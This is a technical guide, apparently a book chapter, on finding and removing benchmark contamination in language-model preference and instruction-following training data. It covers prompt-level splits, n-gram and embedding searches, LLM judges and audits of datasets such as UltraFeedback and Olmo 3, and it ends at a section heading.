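Removing a test split once may not be enough, because datasets often include the same source through several paths. Li, Shang and colleagues found that the training set open-instruct-v1 includes Self-Instruct twice, once directly and once through Alpaca. Exact duplicates of this kind made up 46% of the dataset. Filtering out only the direct copy would leave the other in place.

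Benchmarks also reuse each other's prompts. RewardBench took prompts from AlpacaEval, and *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) then used prompts from RewardBench, with new answers and labels, to build RABench. This benchmark tests whether a reward model can apply a stated principle, such as preferring concise answers. An instruction from Self-Instruct's test set could have reached RABench through AlpacaEval and RewardBench. Training a reward model on RABench's rankings might therefore expose it to AlpacaEval prompts. The exclusion list should also cover benchmarks that the experiment doesn't use.

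### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, the preference dataset Qu and colleagues trained on, included the benchmark TruthfulQA among its original sources. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and Li, Shang and colleagues found 811 of them in UltraFeedback. These make up only about 1.3% of the dataset's roughly 64,000 prompts, so someone who read 100 at random would see about one on average.

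Nathan Lambert reported the overlap in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on the discussion page of a public model leaderboard. He named two models trained on the data, Zephyr-7B-beta (a popular chat model) and one his own institute was building. He thought the overlap probably inflated their scores but gave no measurement. The leaderboard's maintainers asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

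This leak was potentially worse than the one in Skywork's data, where the labels had little to do with the benchmark. UltraFeedback rates answers partly on truthfulness, which TruthfulQA also measures, so a policy trained on these pairs learned which answers to the benchmark's questions were more truthful.

A contaminated model's gain on TruthfulQA doesn't show how much the leak contributed, because preference training can evidently raise the score without the benchmark's questions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues removed benchmark prompts from UltraFeedback before using it, and their 8-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score still rose from 46.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 56.1 after DPO.

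Argilla, a data company, later published a version of UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts. Its Hugging Face collection also includes a larger dataset built on this cleaned version. The earlier, uncleaned version has the same name without the ending "-cleaned", so if a paper says only that it used UltraFeedback, readers can't tell whether the training data included TruthfulQA prompts. This doesn't affect Qu and colleagues' main results, which come from AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

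### Splitting by prompt

After excluding contaminated sources, the researcher divides the remaining data into separate sets by prompt, keeping each prompt's answers and labels together. Dividing preference pairs at random leaks data between the sets, because pairs that share a prompt can end up in different sets.

Suppose people ranked four answers to the request "Suggest a name for a bakery run by two sisters" in the order W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Four answers make six pairs, which a random split might divide like this:

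| Pair | Set |
|---|---|
| W better than X | Training |
| X better than Y | Training |
| Y better than Z | Training |
| W better than Z | Training |
| W better than Y | Test |
| X better than Z | Test |

A standard reward model gives each answer one score. If it has learned the four training pairs, its scores must satisfy r(W) > r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z), so it will get both test pairs right. Its perfect test result therefore doesn't measure how it would judge answers to a new request.

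Splitting pairs at random almost guarantees that some prompts will appear in both the training and test sets. If a prompt has six pairs and each has an independent 20% chance of going into the test set, the chance that a test pair's five other pairs are all in the test set too is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Otherwise, at least one of them is in the training set.

A dataset with one pair per prompt avoids the problem as long as no prompt repeats, but many datasets have more than one pair per prompt. Argilla's larger version of UltraFeedback pairs each chosen answer with every rejected one. Yu and colleagues calculate that RABench's 1,002 rankings are equivalent to 31,806 pairs, about 32 per ranking.

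Counting distinct prompts is a quick way to check whether the training and test sets share any. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, trained a reward model on answers to search-engine queries, with a correctness label for every sentence. They report 2,133 distinct queries, with 1,919 in the training set and 214 in the test set. The two counts add up to the total, so no query is in both sets. Randomly splitting the 93,322 labelled sentences instead would have put most queries in both sets, and the counts would have added up to far more than 2,133.

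This count misses prompts that are nearly the same, so the researcher should form groups of related prompts before splitting:

1. Put all turns of a conversation in one group. Datasets often store a long conversation as several items, each of which repeats the earlier turns.
2. Add other versions of the same request, such as ones that change only a name, a number or an added constraint.
3. Merge groups that have a member in common. If prompt A nearly matches B, and B nearly matches C, all three belong together.
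4. Assign whole groups to the sets at random, and save the assignment so that later experiments can reuse it.

The second step matters most for synthetic data. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, made training prompts by attaching up to six constraints to instructions from a public dataset. Without this step, a project that reuses an instruction with different constraints could train on one version and test on another.

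### Four sets with different uses

A full experiment needs four sets of prompts.

| Set | Use | Risk if its prompts are also in the final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | Learning which answers people prefer | The reward model repeats what it learned about those prompts |
| Policy training | Learning to write better answers | The policy has practised the test |
| Checkpoint selection | Choosing between versions and settings | The winning version's score includes luck |
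| Final evaluation | Measuring the chosen version | |

If the final evaluation is a public benchmark, the researcher needs only the first three sets from their own data. The set for choosing checkpoints should resemble the benchmark but share no prompts with it.

Overlap between the reward model's training prompts and the policy's does less harm than overlap with the benchmark, because the policy writes new answers that the reward model has not seen. But the reward model may judge answers to familiar prompts more accurately than answers to new ones, which would make the rewards during training look more reliable than they are. Ma, Shi and colleagues kept the two sets apart by collecting 9,423 new queries for the policy from the same search engine that supplied the reward model's queries. Users repeat requests, as they do on Chatbot Arena, so new queries still need to be checked for repeats.

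Researchers most often leave out the third set. Ma and colleagues chose their reward-model checkpoint by how well it detected incorrect answers, which is also one of their two main reported measures. They list only training and test queries, with no separate set for choosing the checkpoint. If they used the test queries to choose it, the reported scores are somewhat too high. Their final version detected the worst answer 36.9% of the time, and the version before it 36.4%. With 214 test queries, that difference is about one query, and a lucky choice of checkpoint could easily produce it.

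### Development and unseen benchmarks in Tülu 3

Repeatedly choosing between versions of a training recipe by their benchmark scores can also fit the whole recipe to the benchmark. To address this, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. They used the development suite to choose data, algorithms and settings, and did not look at scores on the unseen suite until the recipe was final.

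| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Safety | Six safety tests | None |

Comparing the suites shows whether an improvement carries over. If a new data mixture raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by five points and the HREF win rate by four, most of the gain would be general. If the HREF win rate did not change, the team would have reason to suspect it had tuned its recipe to AlpacaEval.

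The unseen suite was especially important for instruction following because the Tülu 3 team deliberately trained their model for IFEval. They generated 29,980 training prompts covering its 25 types of constraint, and made another 65,530 by adding constraints of those types to existing instructions. Their IFEval score therefore measures skills the model was trained on.

Pyatkin and colleagues later tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFBench, whose constraint types were not in the model's training data. The model scored 20.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 25.5 after DPO and 28.9 after reinforcement learning. Its IFEval scores at the same stages were 72.8, 81.1 and 82.4. At least some of the improvement carried over to new constraints, but the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable because IFBench is harder.

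An unseen suite can serve as a final test only once, because it becomes part of development if a team changes its recipe after looking at the scores. A small project can do the same by, for example, choosing checkpoints on MT-Bench and keeping Arena-Hard 2.0 for the final result. It has to decide this before it has any results.

### Splitting by type of constraint

Using different prompts for training and testing is not enough for a benchmark such as IFEval, because a policy trained on thousands of requests to avoid commas has practised for IFEval's comma prompts even if it has never seen them. Testing whether the policy can follow unfamiliar instructions requires types of constraint that are absent from training.

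IFBench uses different types of constraints for testing and training. A test constraint might require an answer to contain two statements for every question it asks. Pyatkin and colleagues attached the test constraints to user requests held out of the public WildChat dataset, so neither the requests nor the constraints should have been in earlier training data. Human annotators checked that each request and constraint made sense together, which left 300 prompts.

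The first row of the table shows the policy optimised for IFEval. Five other models were trained on the same constraint types, those from IFEval and the 29 training types from IFBench. The base models have no earlier scores because they could not yet answer in a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
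| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

Tülu 3 8B is a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the table contains three matched pairs. In every pair, the model that started from a chat version scored higher on IFEval, while the model that started from a base version scored higher on IFBench. The IFBench gap for OLMo 2 is two points, which is within the error for 300 prompts, but the other two gaps are 8 and 9.5 points. The base models also used a prompt format that encouraged reasoning, which may explain their advantage on IFBench. A researcher who tested only the familiar constraints in IFEval would have chosen to start from the chat version.

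Further experiments suggest that training on IFEval's own constraint types mostly helps with IFEval. When Pyatkin and colleagues added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types to the 29 training types, the IFEval score was highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less. They also removed whole categories from training, and leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter-case or formatting constraints barely affected it, so models can learn some skills from other constraints but need direct practice for others.

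*VerIF* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. A policy trained on only five kinds of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, with larger gains on the kinds it had trained on. However, these five kinds are broad and include several IFEval types, so many of the types counted as new were similar to constraints used in training.

IFBench has a milder form of the same weakness. Its training and test types both include counting, copying and formatting tasks, so a high score shows that a policy can apply new rules of a partly familiar kind. A stricter split would keep whole categories out of training, but would make the test narrower. Neither split covers constraints that a program cannot check, such as writing in a given style. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* adds FollowBench for those,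 with a language model as judge.

### Inherited datasets, generators and choices

A researcher who separates every prompt correctly still inherits earlier developers' decisions through the datasets and models they build on. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses an automated tool to trace these dependencies for four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. It counts both datasets and the models that generated, filtered or judged the data, and reports 1,060 verified dependencies in chains of up to eight steps. In a wider count of 1,654, at least three-quarters of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release.

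Some of these dependencies connect training with testing. Olmo 3's developers trained it on prompts with constraints from IFEval and from IFBench's training types, and they also report its IFEval score. Adhikesaven and colleagues distinguish this from copying test items, but anyone who starts from Olmo 3 has a model already trained on IFEval's constraints. Comparing an Olmo 3 policy with one from another base model on IFEval would be unfair, even if the new training data were clean.

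NVIDIA handled a similar problem in opposite ways for two Nemotron models. It trained Nemotron 3 Super with reinforcement learning on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and then reported a score on that benchmark. For Nemotron-Cascade, it excluded every software-repair fine-tuning example whose source repository appears in the benchmark. Excluding a whole source also removes related examples whose text doesn't match the test. The equivalent for Arena-Hard would be to leave out all Chatbot Arena conversations.

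Generator models are harder to trace because their names may appear only in code. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An undisclosed generator can carry benchmark prompts into a dataset, as Llama did with Magpie, and can also make a judge or reward model less independent than it seems. For Olmo 3, Qwen3-32B generated preference data and judged answers during reinforcement learning, so a Qwen-based reward model would be a poor choice for ranking Olmo 3's outputs. Nemotron 3 Super's reward model learned partly from Chatbot Arena votes, so those votes would need checking before the model ranked answers to Arena-Hard.

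Developers' use of validation sets also affects the models they release. Of the 1,654 dependencies, 360 were datasets or models that developers had used to evaluate a release or compare versions of it. If developers chose a base model's data mixture by its IFEval score, that choice affects every policy trained from the model. This does little harm when all the policies share one base model, but it can bias a comparison between policies trained from different base models.

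Most of the dependencies were documented in only one kind of source, such as a paper, a model page or a code repository, so a researcher who reads only the paper will miss many of them. Because even the full search found only what developers had disclosed, Adhikesaven and colleagues treat their counts as a minimum and warn that a model with few known dependencies may just be poorly documented.

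## Searching training data for benchmark prompts

Researchers have to compare the training text with the benchmark to find overlaps that developers did not document. The search that takes the least compute looks for copied runs of words. It misses rewordings and translations, so finding those requires a second search that compares meaning.

### How n-gram matching works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). People rarely write the same eight words in a row by chance, so a shared 8-gram suggests that one text copied the other or that both copied a third. The search has five steps:

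1. Normalise both texts: put them in lower case, remove punctuation and markup, and collapse repeated spaces.
2. List every n-gram in every benchmark prompt and record which prompts contain it. This list is the index.
3. Go through each training item and look up its n-grams in the index.
4. For each benchmark prompt that shares an n-gram with the item, compute how much of the prompt the shared n-grams cover.
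5. Flag the item if the coverage passes a threshold, such as 50%.

The search tool built for Tülu measures coverage in tokens, as *Optimsyn* (2026) describes. In words, the measure is:

coverage = words of the benchmark prompt inside a shared n-gram / all words of the benchmark prompt

Overlap is measured as a fraction of the benchmark prompt's length, rather than the training item's, because a copied prompt may sit inside a long conversation. Indexing the benchmark rather than the training data keeps the index small. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions fit easily in memory.

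Suppose a benchmark contains the prompt "Write a short apology email to a customer whose birthday cake arrived two days late." It has 15 words and therefore eight 8-grams. A second benchmark prompt, also 15 words long, is "Answer the question below and explain your reasoning step by step. Why do cats purr?" The table shows the results of an 8-gram search on five training prompts. The first four resemble the cake prompt and the last resembles the cat prompt.

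| Training prompt | Shared 8-grams | Words covered | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy inside a longer message | 8 of 8 | 15 of 15 | Found |
| A copy with "three days" for "two days" | 5 of 8 | 12 of 15 | Found |
| A copy with "client" for "customer" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 15 | Missed |
| "A client's birthday cake came two days late. Draft a brief email saying sorry." | 0 of 8 | 0 of 15 | Missed |
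| "Answer the question below and explain your reasoning step by step. How do vaccines work?" | 4 of 8 | 11 of 15 | False match |

The paraphrase in the fourth row shares no run of more than three words with the original, so no sensible choice of n would find it. The third row changes only one word, "customer", but that word is the eighth of 15, so it appears in all eight of the original's 8-grams, and replacing it leaves none that match.

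The false match comes entirely from the stock sentence at the start. Raising the threshold to 75% would remove the false match and still find the version with "three days", which has 80% coverage. Another solution is to delete any sentence that recurs across a dataset before searching.

### Choosing n

Very short n-grams match almost everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that detects attacks on chatbots, first compared runs of four characters, which removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows. It then used runs of three words instead. Most searches for benchmark prompts use runs of seven to 13 words. Lambert's list of RewardBench matches used seven, and OpenAI's check of GPT-3's data used 13.

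Longer n-grams give fewer false matches but miss more edited copies. If a prompt has fewer than 2n words, changing one word in the middle can hide a copy, because that word belongs to every n-gram. With n = 13, changing any of the 11 middle words of the cake prompt would hide it. With n = 8, only changing the eighth word would, and with n = 7 no single change is enough. Searches of web-scale text can use n = 13, since a web page that copies a test usually copies it whole. For the short requests in AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, 7 or 8 is safer.

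The shorter match length needs a second filter to remove coincidental matches. *MeditronFO* (2026), a data pipeline for medical models, flags any training item that shares an 8-gram with a benchmark prompt. It then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the item only if they differ by no more than half. This keeps items that share only a phrase with the prompt, but still catches lightly reworded copies that contain a shared 8-gram. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) applies a similar test after a 13-gram match, based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

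*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a filter for open-ended requests that compared 12,999 training prompts with IFEval, IFBench, Arena-Hard 2.0 and two creative-writing benchmarks. The filter removed a training prompt if the whole prompt matched a benchmark prompt, or if the two met an n-gram rule and also shared something specific, such as a quoted title, a named person or a long source text. It ignored the proportion of single words that prompts shared, because long writing prompts use much of the same academic vocabulary. It removed only 27 prompts, all for matching the two writing benchmarks.

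A prompt with fewer than n words has no n-grams, so an 8-gram search cannot find "Why do cats purr?" The search tool may silently skip such prompts and report no matches. A researcher should count the skipped prompts and search the training data for each one as a whole string. Some matches will be coincidences, because many people ask the same short questions. Removing them from the training data is still right, because the policy would otherwise train on the exact request in the test.

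### Separate searches for prompts, answers and rubrics

Instruction-following benchmarks contain several kinds of text, and searching them as one block can hide a leak. If a researcher joined a 15-word prompt to a 485-word baseline answer, an exact copy of the prompt would cover only 3% of the combined text, too little to meet any reasonable overlap threshold. Each prompt, answer and rubric therefore needs its own entry in the index, as does each follow-up question in MT-Bench.

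Training examples also have several fields. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search through all turns of each conversation, including system messages, tool outputs and the assistant's replies. Preference data also contain rejected answers, which a search of only the prompts and chosen answers would miss.

Searching for answers requires stricter matching than searching for prompts, because answers from different language models share many openings and polite phrases. A search for leaked preference labels has to check prompts and answers together. A label may have leaked if a training pair contains a benchmark prompt and both answers from a published comparison, such as one from the expert votes released with MT-Bench.

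Rubrics and constraints are the hardest to search for by text, because a phrase like "your answer should contain at least 300 words" could appear in thousands of unrelated prompts. For IFEval, the useful evidence of copying is a match on the request, with or without the constraint. A match on the constraint alone is a sign of optimizing for the benchmark rather than copying its prompts.

### K2-Horizon's scan of 208 benchmarks

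*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes this kind of search on a corpus of trillions of tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence adapted a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, raising the default n-gram length from five tokens to eight for questions. Once the tool finds a shared 8-gram, it extends the match token by token in both texts. Rare n-grams count more than common ones, which would lower the score of a stock sentence like the one in the cat prompt. Short items must match more closely than long ones. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85.

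The team scanned all its data against 208 benchmarks, but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. It had removed 88,625 documents, containing 197,149 matches, from the datasets cleaned so far, and another 8,462 documents awaited removal. Contamination affected no more than 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches.

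This result has little bearing on instruction following. The 18 benchmarks do not include AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard or IFEval, so any copies of their prompts stayed in the training data. A researcher who trains a policy from a K2-Horizon base model would have to repeat the search for these benchmarks, which is possible because most of the data are public. The tool also gives a document a lower score if it copies only the question rather than the whole item. If a benchmark has published answers, a copied prompt could therefore fall below the threshold, even though a leaked prompt alone can raise a model's benchmark score.

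The K2 Team also acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items, so the low rates cover only near-exact copies.

### Embedding search and an LLM judge

Searching training data for benchmark prompts can miss reworded questions. *Catch me if you can!*, published by LMSYS in 2023, describes a 13-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reworded MMLU questions. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, close to GPT-4, though an n-gram search found no contamination in its training data.

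Finding such rewordings requires an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The cake prompt and its paraphrase would score high despite sharing almost no phrases, but two different requests for apology emails might also score high. LMSYS found that embeddings could barely separate a reworded history question from other questions on the same subject. It therefore used embeddings only to retrieve the most similar training items for each test question, then had GPT-4 decide whether each one was a rewording.

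NVIDIA used a more elaborate version of this method for its October 2026 models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes four stages:

1. Reduce each training item to its problem statement and delete text that recurs across its dataset.
2. Compare it with every benchmark question in two ways: the share of the question's 8- and 13-grams that it contains, and the highest cosine similarity between overlapping 512-byte pieces of the two texts. Comparing pieces makes it possible to find a question inside a much longer prompt.
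3. For each benchmark question, shortlist the 20 items with the best combined score and the top two on each measure. Pass a pair to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, only if its n-gram overlap is at least 0.5 or its cosine similarity at least 0.75.
4. Remove the training item if the judge considers it a copy, a paraphrase, or a problem that gives away the answer or method, and rates the unfair advantage at 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

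The pipeline removed 20,671 items, about 0.09% of the post-training data: 14,793 fine-tuning examples and 5,878 reinforcement-learning prompts. They matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks that NVIDIA checked. Of the matched questions, 1,254 came from MMLU-Pro, but about 15% of IFBench's prompts also had a match. Some of the IFBench matches may involve training prompts that share only a constraint with the benchmark prompt, not the whole request, since the judge's labels include problems solved by the same method.

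NVIDIA also found chat-benchmark prompts in other languages, including Chinese, Polish and German, in prompt collections for reinforcement learning from human feedback. One was a well-known puzzle about how to travel a short distance, with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50. An English n-gram search would have missed all of these. Only about 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were severe cases, so a filter based on similarity alone would have removed far more harmless data.

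The workload is manageable for an alignment experiment. With NVIDIA's shortlist, the judge would check at most 19,320 pairs for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, and fewer after the similarity cut-off.

The judge's instructions would need rewriting for open-ended requests, though, because NVIDIA's labels refer to a problem's answer or method, and a request for a poem has neither. It would be better to ask the judge whether a good answer to the training prompt would, with small changes, also be a good answer to the benchmark prompt. By this test, a request for an apology for a late birthday cake matches the cake prompt, but a request for an apology for a cancelled flight does not. People should label a sample of borderline pairs first, so that the researcher can measure how often the judge agrees with them.

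### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

The most detailed search for reworded test items is in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues. In that paper, a training item counts as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes paraphrases and more general problems with the same solution.

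The team chose Olmo 3 because its training data are public. They embedded all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight H100 processors. They compared the data with four benchmarks: CodeForces (competitive programming), MBPP (short Python exercises), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories).

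For each CodeForces and MBPP problem, one study took the 0.1% most similar items in each of five training datasets. A Gemini model judged up to 100 of these at a time, either the closest ones or a random sample, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked those it flagged. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge identified at least 96% of equivalent or exact duplicates and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

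Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest training item was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that item would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. Even above a cosine similarity of 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates, so high similarity alone did not prove duplication.

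Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's search for shared 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram search | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
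| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. These figures probably understate how well the methods work on raw data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered out the easiest matches. But they are a fair measure of what remains after a standard n-gram search, which the datasets researchers download have usually been through.

Filtering also missed exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

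To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR because it had no duplicates in the data. They split 250 of its items into two halves and wrote four semantic duplicates of each item in one half. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned each again with 500 of those examples replaced by the duplicates. The table shows how many points higher the version trained with the duplicates scored after ten passes through the data.

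| Base model | Items with duplicates | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

The models gained 10 to 11 points even on items with no duplicate in training. Topical similarity does not seem to explain this gain. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the items in its own data that were most similar to MuSR, none of them duplicates, barely changed its score. Fine-tuning it on synthetic duplicates of half the benchmark raised its score on the other half by about 20 points.

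The dose of four duplicates per test item in 10,000 examples is less realistic than it appears, because the team estimated that rate for MBPP, whose simple exercises have many equivalents online. Applying it to 125 MuSR items made 5% of the training set duplicates of a single benchmark, although the real data contained no MuSR duplicates. The Olmo result is also the weakest of the three, because part of its gap comes from the clean model's score on held-out items falling from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

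The effect also varies between benchmarks. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised held-out accuracy by 7.2 points, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, another coding test, by 11.7 points, so part of what the model learned was general. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered the score.

All four benchmarks test reasoning or code, where one method can solve many items. Nobody has measured the held-out gain on AlpacaEval or IFEval. It could be much smaller on AlpacaEval, because requests for advice or a short story have less in common. IFEval is closer to the tested benchmarks, because many of its prompts repeat the same few constraints.

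### Testing the search with planted matches

A search may return no matches because the training data is clean or because the search is broken. A single wrong field name can make it skip every prompt. Researchers can test the search by planting known matches and counting how many it finds.

In November, Mehta and Chen searched for benchmark prompts in the training data used in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). They had trained Nemotron 3.5 Super by reinforcement learning on five datasets from their company, Surge AI, one at a time. They compared each benchmark with the training text, including rubrics, of the model version tested on it. One rule, taken from Tülu 3, flags a benchmark item if the 8-grams it shares with a single training item cover more than half of the benchmark item's tokens. A second rule flags a benchmark item if more than half of its 8-grams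 occur anywhere in the training text, which can catch a prompt whose parts are scattered across several training items. They also counted every benchmark item that shared a 13-gram with the training text.

A check of the search used 28 training passages inserted into benchmark items. All 28 produced a 13-gram match, and the rules flagged all 22 of the long passages. The search worked on these exact copies, but its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 100 inserted passages and no misses, that upper limit would fall to about 3%.

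The table gives the results for the four instruction-following benchmarks. A program checks IFBench and a language model judges the other three.

| Benchmark | Items sharing a 13-gram | Highest share of an item's 8-grams in the training text | Gain from training (points) | Gain without the overlapping items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 0 | 0.0% | +4.5 | No items to remove |
| AdvancedIF | 1 | 5.1% | +7.7 | +7.8 |
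| MultiChallenge | 0 | 2.1% | +8.3 | No items to remove |
| ComplexConstraints | 2 | 28.4% | +8.2 | +7.6 |

Neither automatic rule flagged anything in these four benchmarks, but Mehta and Chen judged three of the 75 ComplexConstraints items (4%) to be near-duplicates of training prompts. Surge AI built this benchmark and the training data in the same format, so some resemblance is unsurprising. Without the three items, the gain was 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 13.2, which still excludes zero.

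The audit covers only Surge AI's own training text. AdvancedIF, MultiChallenge and ComplexConstraints are not among the 30 benchmarks that NVIDIA checked, so the base model's training data could have contained them. That leakage would affect scores both before and after Surge AI's training, so much of its effect would cancel out of the gains.

NVIDIA tested whether a search finds reworded questions, which planting exact copies cannot show. It changed every question from two benchmarks in 13 ways, from typing errors to translations, at four strengths. It mixed these with thousands of questions from similar benchmarks that the search should ignore. A model other than the judge wrote the rewordings, so that the judge could not recognise its own style. The table shows how often the search found the original question with at least one of its three methods: n-grams, embeddings or the judge.

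| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Cut down to its beginning | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, which consists of long computer tasks, n-gram matching alone found 26.3% of the changed questions, embeddings alone found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. It found a smaller share on GPQA Diamond (79.1%) because that benchmark's short science questions contain less distinctive text. AlpacaEval's shorter instructions would probably be even harder to match.

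Some misses are excusable, because a heavily cut or generalised question may no longer identify its source. But the search can also miss a real duplicate, because the judge checks only shortlisted items, and the duplicate must be picked out from millions of unrelated training items to reach the shortlist.

A small project can repeat this test in an afternoon. The researcher takes 100 benchmark prompts, makes an exact copy, a copy with one word changed, a paraphrase and a translation of each, and adds them to a copy of the training data. Prompts written after the data were collected serve as the negative cases. The researcher should calculate the share found separately for each type of version, because a single average could look good even if the search misses most paraphrases.

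### What to remove

Before training, removing the training item is almost always better than removing the benchmark item. Losing one of 60,000 preference pairs has almost no effect on the reward model, while losing one of MT-Bench's 80 questions makes every later score less precise. The researcher should remove the whole prompt with all its answers and labels, because deleting only the matching words would leave a damaged prompt with an answer that still fits the benchmark prompt.

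False matches matter more when they are concentrated in one kind of data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that decontamination removed 17.41% of one multilingual dataset (60,367 of 346,751 examples) and attributes most of the removals to false positives, which it describes as common in multilingual data. No other dataset listed with it lost more than 3.3%. A policy trained on the filtered data would have seen fewer multilingual examples because of search errors, and its developers might have blamed the training method for any resulting weakness.

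Checking the removal rate for each dataset makes such errors easy to spot. If one rate is far higher than the rest, the researcher should read about 50 of the matches before deleting anything. If most share only a stock phrase, it is better to use a longer n-gram or add a second filter. The researcher can delete borderline cases if there are few of them. Rufus-Air's developers deleted theirs after adding closer checks for mathematics and science benchmarks, and those checks accounted for only 658 of 4,187 deletions.

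If the overlap is found after training and retraining would cost too much, evaluators can instead leave the matching benchmark items out of every model's score, as Mehta and Chen did. False matches do more harm here. In HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark of office tasks, 27 of the 65 tasks shared a 13-gram with the training text, but the shared strings were only harmless text such as field names and timestamps. Leaving out all 27 discarded over 40% of the benchmark and lowered the measured gain from 12.8 to 11.0 points.

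*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares rules for selecting pre-training data and reports both kinds of removal. The study first rescored its models without the benchmark items that shared a 13-gram with the corpus. It then deleted every matching row from the corpus (0.13% of 630 million) and trained new models. One rule's lead over random selection fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, and the order of the rules did not change. Retraining is the stronger test because it also removes whatever the models learned from the matching text.

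That difference matters more for semantic duplicates. If the MuSR result carries over to other benchmarks, training on duplicates of some prompts also raises scores on the rest, so leaving the matching prompts out of the evaluation would not fully remove the effect of leakage. The researcher would then have to retrain without the duplicates or test the models on new prompts.

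## Testing a model whose training data cannot be searched

When a developer keeps training data private, as Skywork did for its second generation of reward models, researchers can't search the data but can look for traces of the benchmark in the model itself. Some tests need only the model's text output. Others need the probability it assigns to each token, which some commercial services report in part. A few need its activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text, which are available only to someone who can run the model's weights.

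None of these tests can show that a model was not trained on a benchmark, because such training can raise its score without leaving a detectable trace. A positive result can be close to proof or barely better than a guess, depending on the test.

### Letting a base model keep writing

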